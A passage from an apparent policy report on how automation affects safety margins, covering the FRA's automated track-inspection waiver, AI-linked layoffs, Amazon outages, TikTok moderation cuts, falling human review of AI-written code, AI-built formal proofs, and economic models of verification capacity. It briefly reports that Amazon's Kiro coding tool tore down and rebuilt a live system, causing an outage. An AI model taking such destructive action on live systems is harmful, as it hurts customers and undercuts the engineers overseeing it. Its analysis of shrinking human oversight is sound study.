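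Two recent derailments show that automated and visual inspection both have gaps. In July 2025, 24 cars of a Norfolk Southern train derailed at a switch near Browns, Illinois, injuring two people and leaking hazardous materials. Federal investigators blamed the derailment on poor procedures for repairs, testing and coordination between the track and signal departments, according to gHale (2026), *Poor Procedures Led to Derailment, HazMat Release*. An automated geometry system would not have examined the switch. In February 2026 a commuter train derailed in Toronto because screws were loose or missing across nine consecutive ties, which let the rail shift by 3.5 centimetres, according to the official report described in Loriggio (2026), *Overreliance on visual inspections may have contributed to GO train derailment*. Inspectors had missed the defect, and a machine measuring gauge under load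 might have detected the movement.

### From test programmes to the request of 2025

In 2018 the FRA began to let railways test automated track inspection alongside fewer visual inspections, and in 2021 it gave BNSF a waiver to extend its test to more routes. It refused Norfolk Southern a similar waiver in 2022 and then ended the remaining tests. *Automated Track Inspection Goes National*, an article favouring the technology from the think tank Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, reports that a federal appeals court later called the FRA's reasons for refusing BNSF "arbitrary and capricious". A working group of railways, unions and officials met 11 times and closed in March 2024 without agreement. According to *Trains* magazine's *FRA action opens door for increased automated track inspections*, the FRA then proposed a rule under which automated inspections could not eliminate jobs.

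The railways said the tests showed improved safety, as The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology* reported. The Federal Railroad Administration (2025) agreed that the tests showed potential benefits from the machines, but noted that several railways had never reduced visual inspections below the legal minimum during the tests. Those railways' results could show that machines help, but not that it is safe to reduce visual inspections.

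On 24 April 2025 the Association of American Railroads asked to cut visual inspections from twice a week to twice a month, with a machine inspection every month. On 5 December the FRA granted a narrower waiver for five years, open to any railway that meets its conditions.

| | Previous rule | Railways' request | Waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Twice a week | Twice a month | Once a week |
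| Machine inspections | Not required on most freight track | Monthly | Monthly |
| Deadline for acting on a geometry defect | | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Deadline for the most serious geometry defects | | 48 hours | At once |
| Return to the old schedule | | After two months over the limits | The next week |

### The conditions

The FRA sets geometry standards and a speed limit for each class of track. Freight trains may run at up to 60 miles an hour on class 4 track and 40 on class 3. If a stretch of class 4 track meets only the class 3 standard, it has a geometry defect under the waiver. If track has fallen two or more classes, it has a "multiclass drop" defect, which is more serious.

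The railway must act on a defect by the deadline, for example by lowering the speed limit until a crew has repaired the track. The time allowed starts only when a qualified employee has reviewed the machine's data. The FRA requires a prompt review but does not specify how many hours it may take, so a slow review could delay the deadline.

A railway must stay at or below 2.0 geometry defects and 0.1 multiclass drop defects per 100 miles tested. If it exceeds either limit, it must return to two visual inspections a week starting the next inspection week, and may go back to one only when both figures are within the limits again. Each railway divides its routes into groups and applies these rules to each group separately.

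Railways must train their inspectors in the new procedures before the inspectors start using them. They must report every derailment on the waiver routes within 24 hours and send the FRA monthly figures on inspections, defects and missed track, which the agency publishes. The FRA also forbids railways from lowering the speed limit on a whole route just before the machine runs, so that the track has to meet only a looser standard, and then raising it again without making repairs.

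The FRA can suspend the waiver for any railway, even one that has met every condition. In *BMWED-IBT President Tony Cardwell Statement on Automated Track Inspection (ATI) Waiver Decision*, Cardwell (2025), BMWED's president, credited the union's members with forcing these limits on the railways. He said the union supported the machines and opposed only the reduction in human inspections.

### The first months

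Union Pacific began using the waiver on 29 March 2026, and BNSF began using it on its southern routes on 5 April. CSX was due to start on 1 July and BNSF's northern routes on 5 July. Norfolk Southern followed on 2 August. BMWED estimated that nearly a third of the large railways' track miles would be under the waiver from July.

The filings that the railways made before starting show what each method finds.

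| Defects before the waiver, as BMWED reports them | Found by inspectors | Geometry defects among these | Found by machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNSF | 7,142 | 156 | 719 |
| Union Pacific | 645 | 16 | 35 |
| CSX, April 2026 | 252 | 0 | 60 |

Inspectors found far more defects overall than machines did, but machines found two to five times as many geometry defects at BNSF and Union Pacific. The union can still cite BNSF's multiclass drop defects, of which inspectors found at least 42 and machines only 10.

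Results since the waiver began follow the same pattern. BMWED's *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026) reports about 3,573 defects found by inspectors and 454 by machines in the first month. Figures on the union's website add up to 3,170 and 247. Union Pacific's *What Data Shows About Modern Track Inspections and Rail Safety* (2026) reports that machines had found more than 200 geometry defects on its waiver routes since March, five times as many as visual inspections had. Inspectors had found more than 2,100 track conditions, but the company said routine maintenance could safely deal with 96% of the defects they found on those routes.

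In the first month, three of Union Pacific's ten groups exceeded the limit for multiclass drop defects. These breaches may represent very few defects, because its groups average about 220 track miles, and one defect in 220 miles is 0.45 per 100, more than four times the limit. CSX put all 4,516 track miles of its waiver routes into a single group, according to BMWED's *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026). If CSX tests them once a month, it can have four multiclass drop defects, even all on the same short stretch, and stay within the limit. A railway can therefore make a breach much less likely by choosing a large group.

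The limit on all geometry defects is also generous. CSX's machines found 60 defects in 26,730 miles in April, or 0.22 per 100 miles, so the rate could rise almost ninefold before CSX had to restore the second weekly inspection. CSX employees could not confirm a third of the defects the machines reported, which suggests that many were false alarms.

The railways also missed some required machine inspections. BNSF reported more than 1,000 untested miles in the first month and Union Pacific more than 100. BMWED complained that neither company had published its full measurements, and that BNSF's first report contained no derailment data.

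BMWED counted three derailments on Union Pacific's waiver routes in just over a month, while the company reported in September that none had been caused by the track. Both statements can be true, because trains also derail for other reasons. But the company's record of no track-caused derailments is weak evidence, because if those routes normally averaged one every five months, they would still have a 37% chance of having none in that time.

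Union Pacific may also not have reduced its inspections much. BMWED says the company confirmed that it had cut visual inspections to once a week, but the company says it inspects more often than the waiver requires and covered more than 29,000 track miles in June. If those miles were all on its 2,198 miles of waiver track, it inspected that track about three times a week, though the 29,000 miles may include machine runs. The FRA has said it will not accept data as evidence that fewer visual inspections are safe if the railway providing it keeps the old frequency.

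The same problem affects the four Norfolk Southern derailments near Altoona, Pennsylvania, in 2026, two of which happened after the waiver took effect. Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026) reported that the railway had kept all its visual inspections in the region and was using the machines only to supplement them. The waiver therefore cannot have caused the later two derailments through missed inspections.

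### The attempt to fix the floor in law

In May 2026 the House transportation committee voted 35 to 31 to write the twice-weekly visual inspection into law, according to Roll Call's *Surface transportation bill approved by House committee* (2026). The committee's chairman, Sam Graves, had defended automated inspection because it catches problems "invisible to the naked eye".

*Amendment Offered by Ms. Titus of Nevada* (Titus, 2026), which the committee adopted, would also require machine inspections up to four times a year on most freight main lines. It would forbid waivers unless the alternative method detects every kind of unsafe condition, a standard that neither geometry systems nor visual inspection could meet.

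The amendment was part of a large transportation bill that had not passed by the November elections. Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, argued that the new Congress should abandon the bill.

### Judging a floor that can move back

The waiver lengthens the time that some defects go unnoticed and shortens it for others. If a tie fails at a random moment and an inspector notices at the next visit, the average delay is 1.75 days with two visits a week and 3.5 days with one. Under the railways' request, it would have been 7.6 days. A geometry fault that people cannot see goes unnoticed until the machine's next run. If the machine used to run four times a year, that delay averaged 46 days, and monthly runs cut it to 15.

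Union Pacific's figures allow a rough comparison. The machines found about 160 more geometry defects than inspectors did, and finding each of them 31 days sooner removes about 5,000 days of exposure to a defect. If 4% of the 2,100 conditions that inspectors found were urgent, finding those 84 conditions 1.75 days later adds about 150 days. The urgent conditions would have to be over thirty times as dangerous per day as the geometry defects to outweigh the gain. A washout might be, but most worn ties would not. Union Pacific has an interest in the result, but on its figures the waiver probably makes track safer than the old rule with quarterly machine runs.

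But railways could have run the machines monthly without a waiver, and BMWED wants the government to require more frequent machine inspections while keeping two visual inspections a week. That would bring the benefit of frequent machine runs without cutting visual inspections. The case for the waiver therefore depends on cost, because railways may not pay for monthly runs unless they can save on inspectors.

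The waiver's main weakness as a safety floor is that its limits count only geometry defects, while it reduces the inspections that find other defects. If joints and switches deteriorated because inspectors came less often, the geometry figures might not change until much later, although rotten ties do eventually let the gauge widen. The railways already report the defects that inspectors find, but no number of these triggers a return to the old inspection schedule. A second limit, on urgent defects found by inspectors, would close this gap.

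A railway also needs enough inspectors to return to two visits a week. The waiver's conditions do not require it to keep them, and a railway that had dismissed half its inspectors could not restore the old schedule within a week. The rule proposed in 2024 to protect inspectors' jobs would have preserved this inspection capacity, whatever its drawbacks.

The FRA also lowered the minimum inspection frequency before it had good evidence that weekly inspections are enough, and it is using the waiver to collect that evidence. This is defensible because the step is small and the agency can reverse it. But the railways choose which routes to include, and the FRA has not required them to keep similar routes on the old schedule for comparison. Reporting on some promised benefits, such as fewer injuries to inspectors, is optional, and CSX declined.

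After the first year, the agency plans to consider whether to allow even fewer visual inspections. It will not have a full year of results from all four railways until August 2027.

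## Firms adopting AI, 2023 to 2026

American railways needed a federal waiver to replace some human track inspections with machines. Companies that use AI to write software or moderate videos have mostly decided for themselves how many people to keep and how much of the AI's work those people should check. The best evidence on what happened to these companies' safety margins comes from software, because programmers' tools record who reviewed each change.

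### Job cuts that employers attribute to AI

The most widely quoted figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find jobs and counts the cuts American employers announce. Employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts between January and November 2026, or 21% of the total, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). That is two-thirds of all cuts attributed to AI since the firm began tracking them in 2023. AI's share rose partly because other cuts fell. Employers announced 692,510 cuts of all kinds in those eleven months, 41% fewer than a year earlier (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026).

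The monthly count varies widely. Employers cited AI for 1,265 job cuts in October 2026 and 20,992 in November. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, the most of any industry, after Procter & Gamble said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. If that plan accounts for most of the industry's cuts, it may also account for most of the jump in the AI count. Many of those jobs will not be cut for years, and the count doesn't show how many belong to inspectors or maintenance staff.

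Employers probably overstate AI's role. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) pointed out that Challenger's count records the reasons employers give and does not independently measure what caused each cut. An economist at Lightcast, a job-market analysis firm, told the magazine that the firm's data showed no mass replacement of workers. Cameron's *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (2026) reported that economists at Goldman Sachs also saw no wave of AI layoffs yet, and quoted an academic's view that chief executives use AI as a convenient excuse for cuts that please shareholders. Unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

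The count can also miss some of AI's effects, since a company that stops hiring announces nothing. It is therefore a poor measure of how much work AI has taken over, and could be too high or too low.

Safety is still a concern if firms exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. AI that really does the dismissed workers' tasks may also do some of their checking, but if AI was only an excuse, fewer people are left to do the same work, as happened at British Energy.

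### Amazon's job cuts and outages

Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025, mostly in middle management, and another 16,000 in January 2026, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told staff in June 2025 that AI would let the company manage with fewer people. In October he attributed the cuts to company culture, while an internal memo about them mentioned "transformative technology". Amazon was under no obvious financial strain. It had just passed Walmart to become the largest company on the Fortune 500 and planned $200 billion of capital spending in 2026.

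Two sets of outages followed. In mid-December 2025 a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, went down for 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report that GeekWire summarised. The newspaper's sources said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes. Last Week in AWS, a commentary site, reported that Kiro had torn down and rebuilt a live system, which disabled a tool that customers in mainland China used to track their spending. Amazon called the incident a "user error", Fortune (2026) reported.

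The second set hit Amazon's shopping website in early March 2026. During an outage on 2 March, customers saw the wrong delivery times, and the outage reportedly caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. Three days later, shoppers could not check out for six hours. The site had four severe incidents within a week.

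Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the website's technology, devoted a meeting on 10 March to the outages. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), which reprinted the Financial Times report, said that a briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" and listed AI-assisted changes among their features. The note also acknowledged that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for new uses of AI. Roytburg, also citing the Financial Times, reported that Amazon deleted a reference to AI from the note before the meeting. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change.

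Amazon disputed much of this. It said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, none involved AI-written code, and AWS was not affected. In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool took from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems had let the mistake spread too far. The company also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI, and told Rogelberg (2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior approval for AI-assisted changes.

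These accounts conflict less than they seem to. An engineer who follows an AI tool's advice and types the command by hand makes an AI-assisted change that contains no AI-written code. The original note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's reply covered incidents from about one week. The Safety Mag cited internal guidance for a 90-day period in which changes to critical systems needed extra approvals, more documentation and automated checks. That guidance could apply to all such changes, with or without AI, which would fit Amazon's denial. The accounts still contradict each other on whether a sign-off rule specific to AI ever existed.

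Amazon also said it had seen no compelling evidence that incidents were more common with AI tools, but it gave no data that outsiders could check, according to an extract from The Register in Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*. Even if AI-assisted changes are no riskier than others, AI could cause more outages by increasing the number of changes. For example, if one change in a thousand causes a severe incident and AI doubles the number of changes from 1,000 to 2,000 a week, severe incidents rise from one a week to two.

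The cluster of four incidents is hard to interpret without knowing how often the site usually had severe incidents. If it usually had one a week, chance alone would produce a week with at least four about once a year. If it usually had one a month, such a week would occur about once in 200 years.

There is no public evidence that the job cuts caused the outages. Most of the people who left in October were managers, and nobody has shown that any of the dismissed staff would have caught the errors. The better-supported conclusion is that Amazon encouraged engineers to use AI before it had settled how to check the results, as it acknowledged in a briefing note.

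Amazon then tightened its checks within days. It had a strong reason to act, because its online store loses sales as soon as it stops working, much as a nuclear station loses revenue when its reactors shut down.

### TikTok's moderators in London

A harmful video costs TikTok money much less directly than an outage costs Amazon. In 2025 TikTok announced more than 400 redundancies in its London trust and safety team, which protected users from abusive and other harmful content. Union leaders and campaigners wrote in an open letter to a parliamentary committee (TUC, *Unions and online safety campaigners call on MPs*) that TikTok was replacing these staff with unproven AI and poorly paid workers in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines.

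The letter gave little reason to think that a cost shock had forced the cuts. Its signatories, who were campaigning against the cuts, reported that TikTok's British and European revenue had grown 40%, which makes financial distress an unlikely explanation. They also noted that the company announced the cuts eight days before staff were due to vote on union recognition, and accused it of trying to break the union.

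TikTok argues that automation has improved moderation. Alistair Law, its policy director for northern Europe, told MPs in March 2026 that in the third quarter of 2025 TikTok removed 99.3% of content that broke its rules before any user reported it (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). He said it took down 90% of this content before anyone had watched it and 95% within 24 hours.

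The committee complained that TikTok had not supplied data to support its case. TikTok had written to the committee twice about the London teams, in October and November 2025. At the March hearing, the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked whether the platform had more or less misinformation than a year earlier. Law said he would have to check the figures, and Onwurah asked him to send them.

The 99.3% figure is not enough to answer her question because TikTok can count only the violations it finds. Suppose users post 1,000 harmful videos. The software removes 700, TikTok removes five more after users report them, and nobody catches the other 295. Of the 705 videos TikTok removed, it removed 700, or 99.3%, without a report, but almost 30% of the harmful videos are still online. If TikTok then dismisses the people who review reports and removes only two reported videos instead of five, the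 figure rises to 99.7%.

The figure also covers July to September 2025, when TikTok had only just announced the cuts, so it is weak evidence about moderation after the staff left. To test the company's claim, an outsider would need to randomly sample videos that people watched before and after the cuts and compare the share that broke the rules.

### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed study of AI and human checking found no sign that quality fell when output doubled. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in merged *pull requests*. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before the company accepts, or merges, it.

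The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The changes also became larger, so splitting work into smaller pieces does not explain how developers met the target.

In a comparison-group study of these developers, He and colleagues attributed a gain of roughly 50% to the developers' own use of AI. The researchers could not tell how much of the remaining increase, which reached everyone at about the same time, was due to AI.

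The share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, which suggests that AI did not let many more faults through. Developers were also no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code.

Human review did not keep pace, however. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The rough estimates below combine the growth in pull requests with the share that people reviewed.

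| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People therefore commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but about nine times as many went through without human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved twice as many without comment.

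The steady rate of reversals is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The company may have been reviewing some code more than it needed to. Kennet similarly found no increase in engine failures when US airlines began running engines longer between overhauls. Automated reviewers may also catch faults that tired people miss.

But a developer reverses a change only after somebody notices a problem, and people were reading less of the code. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests as a whole, and the researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They had no records of outages or security breaches and warned that they could not rule out harm to quality.

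The company was also an unusually favourable place to introduce AI. It paid for unlimited use of the tools, and most of the gain came in newer code. A firm with old software and a tight budget might gain less output. If it had cut staff because it expected the gain, it would also have fewer reviewers.

### Human review in open-source projects

Studies of open-source software also find that AI-written changes often get little human attention. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, compared AI-generated pull requests on GitHub with human-written ones in the same projects. Most of the AI-generated ones received no review, and AI agents did most of the reviews of the rest. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written by people using AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Projects approved such changes faster and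 with less scrutiny when they came from outsiders than from core members.

At the company He and colleagues studied, however, human review fell for AI-written and other changes alike. Comparing pull requests by the same developer in the same month, they found that people were about as likely to review AI-written changes as others, and left slightly more comments on them.

Many open-source projects have only one or two active developers, so a low review rate may be normal for them. Trends over time are more informative. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked more than 2,000 AI-related code repositories belonging to 224 organisations. For developers it classed as "fleet operators", apparently people who run many AI agents at once, the share of pull requests that another person reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

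Reviewers also left fewer comments per thousand lines of code on changes with no trace of AI. This suggests that people had less time for reviewing in general, although some of those changes may have contained AI-written code that the study could not detect. Checking capacity was becoming scarce, and economists have begun to model this constraint.

Review rates are a useful early-warning measure, but none of these studies linked their decline to an accident or a serious outage. The studies show that safety margins shrank, but not how much danger this created.

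### Cheaper proofs that software is safe

AI can also make one safeguard, *formal verification*, much cheaper. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, such as never writing data outside the memory set aside for it. Testing may miss an input that causes a failure, but a proof covers every input within its stated limits. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step, so nobody has to read the proof.

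Formal verification used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to prove security properties of 123 open-source code libraries.

The project started from existing *fuzz tests*, which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Software converted each test into a precise statement that the program would never make a memory error, and Claude had to prove it for every input up to 64 megabytes. The proofs totaled about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed and prepared fixes.

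This is strong evidence that AI can add to a safety margin as well as reduce one. Computers can now do a kind of checking that was previously too expensive for most firms, without taking reviewers' time. Incumbents can buy the same tools as their rivals, so the fall in cost does not benefit only the firms that automated first.

The proofs cover only the properties that someone chose to state. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs get cheaper, the difficult part becomes correctly describing what the software should do. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this view, but the point is sound. A program can be free of memory errors and still charge customers the wrong price, and a proof of memory safety would not have stopped the Amazon engineer who followed outdated advice. Like the machines that measure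 railway track, verification tools find more of the faults they are designed to find and none of the others.

A firm that dismisses its reviewers because proofs are cheap could lose checks that the proofs do not replace. Anthropic's results show that the safeguard is feasible on a large scale, but not that firms under pressure to cut costs will use it.

### Human-driven fleets and driverless rivals

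Amazon and TikTok adopted AI while their businesses were growing, and the software company in He's study set its own target. None of them was an incumbent undercut by a cheaper, AI-equipped rival. These cases show how a firm can weaken its own checks by automating. They are not examples of this report's central case, in which a rival automates, prices fall, and a firm that still relies on people cuts safety to survive.

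Human-driven taxi and truck fleets that compete with driverless ones are a natural place to look for eroding safety margins. A fleet with human drivers cannot quickly match the costs of a competitor that pays none, and much of its safety margin comes from vehicle maintenance and its drivers' rest and experience. Truck drivers lost some of that margin after 1980, when new competitors pushed freight rates down.

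If a driverless service pushed fares down, taxi drivers' incomes would fall by a larger percentage than fares, because their cars would cost as much to run as before. A driver who takes $30 an hour in fares and spends $10 of it on the car keeps $20. If fares fell by 15%, the driver would take $25.50 and keep $15.50, which is 22.5% less. Drivers might make up for lower fares by working longer, as Belzer argued that truck drivers do. They could also recover some of the money by putting off new tyres or brakes.

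The result could also be better. Some drivers would leave for other work, which would reduce the number of taxis and support fares for those who stayed. If driverless cars crash less often than human-driven ones, passengers might be safer on average while the remaining human-driven taxis became more dangerous, as happened in the American industries that faced Chinese imports.

Researchers could test this well because driverless services start in different cities at different times. They could compare crashes per mile among human-driven taxis in cities that have a driverless service and cities that do not yet have one. If the trucking estimates applied to taxis, a 22.5% fall in pay would mean between 4.5% and 21% more crashes. Detecting the larger increase reliably would take records of about 450 crashes before the driverless service arrived and as many afterwards, even if nothing else changed.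 Detecting the smaller one would take about 8,000 in each period. Overdue maintenance and longer working hours should show up much sooner.

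## Economic models of AI competition and the conduct of AI developers

Nobody has yet measured what happens to an incumbent's safety when a rival uses AI to undercut it, but economists have modelled how firms that adopt AI compete, check its work and pay for its failures. Four models from 2026 have differing implications for safety margins. All four are theoretical, and any figures in them come from assumed values, not measurements of real firms.

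### Why competing firms may automate too much

A company that replaces a worker with AI saves a wage, but some other company loses a customer's spending. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model an industry of *N* identical firms whose workers also buy its products. Each automated task saves the firm *s*, the wage minus the cost of the AI. It also costs the industry *ℓ* in sales:

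*ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*

Here *w* is the wage, *η* is the share of lost pay that displaced workers recover through new jobs or benefits, and *λ* is the share of their income that workers spend on the industry's products. All firms sell at the same market price, so they share the lost sales equally, and the firm that automated bears only *ℓ*/*N* of the loss. Each further task is harder to automate than the last, and *k* sets how quickly the difficulty rises. A firm therefore automates a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks, while the firms' joint profit would be highest at (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. The excess, *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, grows with the number of competitors.

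Suppose a task costs $100 when a person does it and $30 when AI does it. Displaced workers recover 30% of their pay, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so each automated task reduces the industry's sales by $35. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use these proportions as an illustration. Suppose also that the cost of fitting AI into the work rises steadily from zero for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest.

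| Number of firms | Lost sales each firm bears per task it automates | Share of tasks automated | Average profit gain per task, automated or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $35.00 | 35% | $6.1 |
| 2 | $17.50 | 52.5% | $4.6 |
| 7 | $5.00 | 65% | $1.6 |
| Very many | Almost nothing | 70% | Almost nothing |

With very many firms, competition eliminates the owners' entire gain from automation, and workers lose wages too. Holding back does not protect a firm, because it still loses sales when its rivals automate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a tax on each automated task would correct the excess automation. With seven firms, the right tax would be $30 per task. A tax on profits would not work, because it takes the same share of profit whatever a firm decides, so the most profitable decision stays the same. More productive AI increases the excess, because each firm also automates to take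 sales from the others, and those gains cancel out.

The model's weakest assumption is that displaced workers recover only part of their pay. If they recover all of it, the excess automation disappears, and if they end up earning more than before, competing firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that workers displaced in the past have suffered large, lasting losses of earnings. The model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products, but this matters less. If owners spent half of their profits there, seven firms would still automate about 61% of their tasks, compared with the 35% that would maximise their joint profit. The model's distinctive prediction is that profits will fall while firms lay off many workers, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that displacement has not reached the scale needed to test it.

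This model does not include safety. But if it is right, an incumbent's profits may shrink even if it automates to match its rivals, and low profits are one of the main causes of smaller safety margins.

### When checking becomes the scarce resource

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that human checking will limit what the economy gains from AI. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) Their simplified model ranks all tasks from 0, the easiest to automate, to 1, the hardest, and gives each task *i* two costs:

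cost to automate = *i* / *K*

cost to verify = *w* × *t*(*i*) / *S*

*K* stands for computing power and accumulated knowledge, *w* for the checker's wage, *t*(*i*) for the time needed to check whether the work was right, and *S* for the checker's experience. A firm automates a task when automation costs less than the wage, but it can afford to verify the result only if verification costs less than a budget *B*. Catalini and colleagues call the tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone".

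If a checker earns $100 an hour, a result takes an hour to confirm, and the firm will pay up to $80 for the check, the check is affordable only if the checker's experience is above 1.25. More computing power makes more tasks worth automating but does not change this threshold. If experienced checkers leave, tasks that were affordable to verify no longer are. Experience comes from routine work or deliberate practice and fades over time, so a firm that automates the routine work also reduces its future supply of checkers.

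Catalini and colleagues measure the resulting risk as (1 − *τ*)(1 − *v*)*L*, where *L* is the amount of work AI does, *v* is the share that people can verify, and *τ* is how closely the AI follows what people intended. If a society tolerates a fixed amount of this risk, raising the verified share from 50% to 75% lets AI do twice as much work. They expect firms to deploy unverified AI anyway, because firms keep the gains while other people bear part of the losses.

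At the software company that doubled its output, human review did not keep pace, which fits the first half of this account. But quality did not measurably fall, so the case does not support the second half.

The model's weakest assumption is that checking gets cheaper only when people become more experienced or learn the results sooner. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checking another AI may share its blind spots, but they assume this penalty rather than derive it. The machine-checked proofs that Claude wrote for open-source software are a counterexample to the assumption about cost. A proof checker does not share an AI model's blind spots, so more computing power also makes checking cheaper for properties that people can state exactly. The formula also counts the whole wait as a cost, because it treats the checker as liable until the outcome is known. This probably overstates the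 cost for an investment that takes years to show results.

Catalini and colleagues also take the budget *B* as given, so their model cannot show whether competition would lead a firm to spend more or less on checking.

### How a better automated checker can weaken human skill

An organisation can lose its checking skill without any competitors and without passing any harm on to others. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation that pays for every error it misses. Its people and its automated checker each contribute evidence about whether a piece of work is faulty, and the evidence adds up:

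*d*² = 0.25 + *K* + *G*

*d* measures how well the organisation can tell faulty work from sound work. The 0.25 is people's ability to do this without special training, *K* is their trained skill, and *G* is the automated checker's contribution, which falls to zero when the checker fails. If the organisation accepts false alarms on 5% of sound work, the chance of catching an error is Φ(*d* − 1.645), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Skill fades by 15% in each period unless the organisation pays for practice or training.

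The result depends on one condition. If *m* is the probability of missing an error while the checker works, then

∂²*m* / ∂*K*∂*G* > 0

The better the checker, the fewer errors a given gain in human skill prevents, so the organisation buys less skill. Gan and Gan calculated what three organisations would do if they differed only in the quality of their checkers. In each case the checker fails after working for a long time.

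| Automated checker | Routine practice kept | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, *K* is 0.48 and *G* is 16. Adding the 0.25 gives a *d*² of 16.73, which is enough to catch almost everything. When the checker fails, *d*² drops to 0.73.

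Over the long run, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest checker, and its total costs are lower, so it has not made a mistake. It does worse only when checkers fail, missing 41.3% of errors while the other misses 23.0%. A rule requiring each organisation to catch at least half of all errors whenever its checker fails would add no cost for the organisations with the two weaker checkers, but would raise costs by about 15% for the one with the best.

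Limited liability makes the loss of skill worse. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm from its errors catches 23% of them when the checker first fails, compared with 50% for one that bears all the harm.

Retraining after a failure does not help immediately. If skill fades by 10% a period and new training takes four periods to work, the organisation must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, times the skill it needs. An American railway that had dismissed its track inspectors would face the same problem if its waiver required it to restore the second weekly inspection.

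The most doubtful assumption is that human skill and automated checks substitute for each other. Some tools make expert judgement more valuable, and an organisation using them would have reason to keep its experts. Gan and Gan chose their values for illustration, so the 21.5% figure is not a forecast.

There is some evidence that skill declines after AI is introduced. In one study, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study did not assign clinics at random, so changes in patients or in doctors' effort could explain part of the fall. Some regulators already require practice. American airline pilots, for example, must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

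### When competition raises spending on safety

Tsoy (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. In Tsoy's model, one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms for a fee. Tsoy's example is travel agencies with AI chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra safety training.

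If the firms do some of this training themselves, each one's model ends up with a level of safety training equal to

(*βbA*/*λ*)^(1/(1+*β*))

Here *b* is the accident cost that training can remove, *β* is how quickly training removes it, *λ* is the price of a unit of training, and *A* is how much profit the firm loses when its cost per sale rises.

A safer chatbot lowers an agency's cost per sale, so the agency can sell more, partly by taking customers from other agencies. Because it ignores their losses, it spends more on safety training than would maximise the industry's joint profit. The layoff model works the same way, with competing firms laying off too many workers because layoffs lower their own costs.

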